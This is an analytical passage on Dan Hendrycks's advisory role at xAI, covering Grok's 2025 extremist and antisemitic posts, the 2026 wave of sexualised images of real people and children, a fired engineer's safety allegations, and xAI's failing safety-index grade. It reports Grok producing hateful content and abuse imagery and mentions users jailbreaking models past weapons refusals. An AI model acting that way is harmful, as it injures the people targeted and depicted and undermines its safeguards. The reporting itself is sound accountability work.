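Hendrycks has said little in public about the advice he gave. The only exchanges known in any detail are his email to Igor Babuschkin and his first meeting with Musk, which he described to TIME. Both came before his appointment. Goldman called him close to Musk in 2024 but did not say how often the two spoke or what they discussed.

There seems to be no public case of xAI refusing Hendrycks's advice or changing a release because of it. The nearest thing to a refusal is xAI's removal of the utility tests and circuit breakers from its framework, but that may not have gone against his wishes, since he could have decided that the tests were not ready to serve as limits. Advisers often keep disagreements private to stay useful, so the lack of a known dispute is weak evidence that xAI listened to him.

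Hendrycks may have influenced Musk's support for SB 1047, since he had strong reasons to raise the subject with him. But Musk had called AI an existential threat since 2014 and had campaigned for regulation, as Nolan noted, so he may have needed no persuading. Neither man appears to have said that Hendrycks changed Musk's mind.

### Why he stopped advising

According to a news aggregator's summary, Hendrycks said around November 18, 2026, that he no longer advises AI companies because they are too constrained to improve matters much. The summary may not preserve his exact wording, and it does not single out xAI. He had joined xAI, though, because he believed that advising a powerful company was better than leaving it without his advice.

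The reason he gave for leaving fits what he had said in 2023 about competitive pressure, which limits what a company can do for safety even when its leaders agree with their adviser. It also suited him that day because CAIS was launching its campaign against Anthropic, and a departure on principle looked better than one to remove a conflict of interest, though he may have left for both reasons.

Hendrycks may have stopped advising xAI by then, but Constantin's report of the DealBook Summit does not name the companies he had just left. News stories still called him xAI's adviser in July 2025, but the evidence after that is weak. If his xAI role ended later that year, he had no part as an adviser in the framework's 2026 revision or the broader tests of Grok 4.20.

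On the DealBook panel, he called for an indefinite pause on the largest AI training runs. He would exempt narrow systems such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, and let companies keep selling access to their existing models. Meanwhile, they could make those models more reliable and help repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. He said that he had once preferred narrow technical rules, but that companies had blocked them for years and "we're going to need a more blunt intervention".

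Max Hodak, a co-founder of Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink, objected on the same panel that enforcing a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". That seems too strong for the pause Hendrycks described, at least at first, because the largest training runs need enormous data centres that are hard to hide. The objection gets stronger if developers learn to reach the same capabilities with much less computing power, since inspectors would then have to watch far more places.

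## What does xAI's safety record say about the arrangement?

By mid-2026 xAI had the lowest safety grade of the big American AI developers. The incidents that made it notorious were mostly failures of content moderation, meaning control over what a chatbot writes or draws. Hendrycks works on catastrophic risk, so these incidents are weak evidence about his advice. xAI's small safety staff and weak internal rules are more relevant, because one would expect a safety adviser to press for improvements in both.

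News stories last called Hendrycks an xAI adviser in July 2025, so Grok's offensive posts that year fall within his time there, but the 2026 image scandal may have come after he left.

### Grok's harmful outputs

On 14 May 2025 Grok began telling people on X, Musk's social network, about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they asked about something else. X users had been asking Grok to settle their arguments for months, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. The company promised to publish its system prompts, review changes to them more strictly and monitor Grok's answers around the clock. No regulator seems to have acted.

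Eight weeks later, on 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and attacked Jews in a series of posts that lasted about 16 hours, according to 80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler*. Over the preceding holiday weekend, xAI had changed Grok's published instructions to tell it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, as Czopek (2025) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. xAI apologised but instead blamed a software update, which it said had brought back old instructions that made Grok echo extremist posts by X users. It said the underlying model was not at fault, and then removed the old instructions.

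A Turkish court ordered a block on some Grok posts that had insulted President Erdoğan, and Poland's government said it would complain to the European Commission. xAI's promises in May did not prevent this. xAI did not call either of the July changes unauthorised, so its reviewers had either approved them without foreseeing the result or never looked at them. The following evening xAI unveiled Grok 4.

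The image scandal was much larger and harmed identifiable people. Around the turn of 2026, X users began asking Grok to edit photographs of real people to show them undressed or in sexual poses. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly rating by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, collects the main figures. Bloomberg reported about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over 24 hours. Researchers estimated a total of about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including around 23,000 of children.

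xAI first blamed its users. On 4 January the company warned that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 15 January it said that it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing images of real people into revealing clothing. The Guardian then found that people could still make such images in the separate Grok app and post them on X, as the Future of Life Institute notes.

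Governments reacted more strongly than they had in 2025. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations into X, and California's attorney general opened one into xAI. In March three teenagers filed a class action against xAI, alleging that its image generator had used photographs of them to produce and distribute child sexual abuse material.

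The safeguards still had gaps in October. At a New York City Council hearing on the 16th, the council's speaker, Julie Menin, showed that Grok could generate a sexualised image of her within seconds, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. The company's witness said its safety team could investigate, but did not directly address the images. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, testified about her legal dispute with the company over explicit images and videos that Grok had allegedly made of her. One demonstration can't show how often the safeguards fail, and xAI's January promise covered only the Grok account on X. But xAI had nine months to close the other routes, which was enough time if it had treated the problem as urgent.

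### The safety staff and Devin Kim's allegations

Devin Kim, the former xAI engineer who became president of CAIS in June 2026, has given the most detailed account of xAI's safety staff. *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) confirms that Kim testified at the October hearing and sued xAI over his dismissal.

According to BAM Law's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, the engineer joined xAI in 2024 on its post-training team, which shapes a model's behavior after its initial training. xAI dismissed him in September 2025, within weeks of publishing the final version of its risk management framework. On 9 June 2026, three days before SpaceX's planned public offering, he sued xAI and SpaceX in Santa Clara County, California.

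Kim alleges that he repeatedly warned xAI that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, from encouraging discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report, Kim says that Musk expected proper safety testing, but that Kim's supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored Musk's instructions and rejected the safeguards Kim proposed. Kim says that Ba fired him just before he was due to present to company leaders on safety. He accuses both companies of retaliation and wrongful discharge and seeks unspecified damages. Neither company immediately answered Reuters's request for comment, and no ruling seems to have followed.

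In New York, Kim testified that only three of the company's 200 technical employees had worked on safety training during his time there. He said he had warned that Grok could help people make bombs and biological weapons. According to Kang, Kim testified that his boss had called safety work useless because AI would kill everyone anyway, and that the company had pressed him to bypass safety features.

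All of this remains unproven. Kim stands to gain from the lawsuit, and he now runs an organisation that campaigns on AI risk. The staffing figure is probably his easiest claim to test, since xAI could rebut it with its own records. But the figure covers only safety training, so it might exclude employees who moderate content, write policy or test finished models.

The company has hardly addressed the substance of Kim's claims. It missed the council's first hearing on 5 October despite a subpoena, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta sent representatives. It agreed to appear only after the council said it would ask a judge to enforce the subpoena, according to Bot Mutiny's *SpaceX Agrees to Testify to NYC Council on AI Safety After Subpoena* (2026), which relies on CNBC's reporting. The company then sent Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a senior manager of government affairs, who said under oath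 that she was unaware of Kim's dismissal and allegations.

Menin told reporters that she believed Castillo Madrid was lying. Carmen De La Rosa, who chairs the council's technology committee, called the company "unable to produce answers to basic questions" in The Riverdale Press' *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions,’ De La Rosa on SpaceXAI* (2026). A government affairs manager might not follow a personnel dispute, although this one had been in the national news for four months. Either way, Kim's account of the safety team went unanswered at the hearing.

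His figures don't cover staffing after xAI joined SpaceX in February 2026, because he had left five months earlier. There are few signs of improvement. The Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team". Castillo Madrid referred to a safety team in October, but its size is not public.

CAIS announced Kim's appointment about a week before he sued. If Hendrycks was still advising xAI, his nonprofit had hired someone who was about to accuse the company of breaking the law, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he put protecting xAI above everything else. But it is not known whether Hendrycks knew the lawsuit was coming, or whether Kim had taken his concerns to him while both were connected to the company. If Kim did, and Hendrycks raised them with Musk, the dismissal would be strong evidence that Hendrycks's access gave him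 little influence.

### How xAI compares with its rivals

The Future of Life Institute published its latest index in July 2026. Seven outside experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey of the companies. They graded each company against fixed standards rather than against the others, and the institute averaged their grades. xAI came seventh with an F, ahead of only DeepSeek of China and Mistral of France.

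| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment: tests for dangerous capabilities, including by outsiders | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms: safety benchmarks, privacy, response to incidents | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks: published rules for severe risks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety: plans and research for keeping control of advanced AI | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
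| Governance: company structure and protection of whistleblowers | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing: openness about models, risks and policy | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| Overall | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |
| Score out of 4.3 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |

xAI had been doing better. In July 2025 it scored 1.23 and ranked fourth of seven, just ahead of Meta, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). A year later its score had almost halved. The scores aren't perfectly comparable, because the institute has since added indicators for major incidents and military use.

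The image scandal explains much of xAI's low rank. Reviewers cited the mass generation of child abuse material when they failed the company on current harms. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, the two Chinese companies just above it, each got a C- there. If xAI had also received a C-, its overall score would have been about level with theirs, but still far behind Meta and the leading three.

The criticisms closest to Hendrycks's own work concern the other areas. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing, including a lack of data on whether its models could speed up AI research. The Future of Life Institute also found that xAI had no procedure linking a breached limit to a release decision. xAI's framework provided for no "advisory, audit, or oversight body" and did not specify who makes such decisions. Three years after Hendrycks's appointment, xAI's rules gave no one in a position like his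 a formal role in release decisions, though he was a single outside adviser rather than an advisory body and may have left by then.

xAI could object that the index rewards companies for publishing documents. It did not submit a survey response, while its four rivals in the table did, and the institute admits that it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor practice. Hendrycks would find it harder to dismiss the panel. One member, David Krueger, initiated the CAIS statement on extinction, and the indicators for current harms include benchmarks from CAIS.

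xAI received a failing grade, but none of the nine companies scored above a C+. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

### Offensive content and catastrophic risk

Some AI safety researchers think Grok's offensive posts are irrelevant to the dangers Hendrycks studies. One commenter on a safety forum argued in 2025 that a model's risk depends mainly on its capability. On this view, training a chatbot not to write offensive things does nothing to stop a much more powerful successor from escaping human control, and a company that skips such training is not neglecting existential risk. By that standard, Musk's decision to build frontier models at all would be more serious, and Hendrycks knew about it when he joined.

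That argument works fairly well for the posts about South Africa and Hitler, which were vile but which nobody could use to make a weapon. It works less well for biological and chemical weapons, where xAI itself relied on refusals and filters. Its own tests showed that Grok 4 knew enough about these weapons to be dangerous, so a user who could talk the model out of refusing would have removed the main protection. Futurism reported that OpenAI's Boaz Barak joked after the launch that even DeepSeek R1, an easily manipulated Chinese model, "at least sometimes requires jailbreak" (a trick to get past its safeguards). *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out that when xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 that August, the company did not say whether the model met the limit on answering dangerous biology and chemistry questions.

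The failures also shared causes with more dangerous ones. According to xAI, someone made an unauthorised change in May 2025 to the instructions of a chatbot used by millions of people. In July an update had effects xAI didn't foresee, and the posts continued for most of a day. A company that can't control its prompts may struggle to protect a model that could help with a cyberattack. Sexualised images are further from Hendrycks's research, but xAI's response in January is also a poor sign of how it would handle a more serious incident. The company first warned users, and its fix left an obvious gap.

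### What follows for Hendrycks

He does not seem to have commented publicly on the South Africa replies, the antisemitic posts or the sexualised images. Wolfshead Online, a pseudonymous blog hostile to the AI safety movement, accused him of "complicity" for saying nothing about the May incident or an earlier one in February 2025, when Grok suppressed criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. The blog offers no evidence about what he said privately, and content moderation was not his subject.

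Hendrycks did speak publicly about xAI in July 2025, days after the antisemitic posts, to dispute a claim about its testing of Grok 4. His correction favoured xAI when it most needed defending, and he said nothing publicly that month about its most visible failure. He also does not seem to have organised anything against xAI like the November 2026 statement against Anthropic.

Wolfshead Online holds the harshest view of the appointment, that Musk "bought insurance" against moral criticism. Some people in AI safety had a milder version of this worry in 2023, when they feared that Hendrycks's name would look like an endorsement by the whole field. Evidence for it would be someone his name had reassured, such as an investor who asked fewer questions or a researcher who joined xAI because of him, but no such person seems to have come forward. xAI did put his name on its first website, when his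 reputation would have been most useful because the company had no safety record yet. His reputation gave xAI little protection later. Rivals called the company reckless while he was its adviser, and by 2026 it faced a failing grade, a subpoena and several investigations.

A more favorable view is that xAI's safety practices would have been worse without Hendrycks. He hoped to have this effect when he joined, but nobody seems to have argued since that he did. Showing it would require a record of a test, safeguard or delay that xAI adopted at his urging and would otherwise have skipped. The best candidates are the tests in its draft framework. xAI's grades slightly support this view, since it scored higher than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud on risk assessment and safety frameworks, where his advice would most likely show. However, neither of those companies had published a framework, and xAI would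 probably have written one without him because of its promise at the Seoul summit.

Hendrycks himself came closest to saying that he had made little difference when he reportedly explained why he no longer advises AI companies. Proving it would require his recommendations to xAI and the company's decisions on them, and neither is public. Kim's allegations suggest how his advice could have had little effect. If Musk wanted safety testing and Ba could still refuse it, an adviser would have had to persuade the people who trained Grok as well as Musk. Kim's account warrants some caution, because it puts the blame on Ba rather than on Musk or anyone who advised him, and Kim now works for Hendrycks's organisation.

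The public evidence best fits the view that Hendrycks lent xAI credibility but changed very little there. That credibility was probably worth most to the company in 2023. He plausibly influenced its choice of tests, but his influence did not give it an adequate safety team or rules that could stop a release. The most important thing he and xAI have not disclosed is whether he asked for either.
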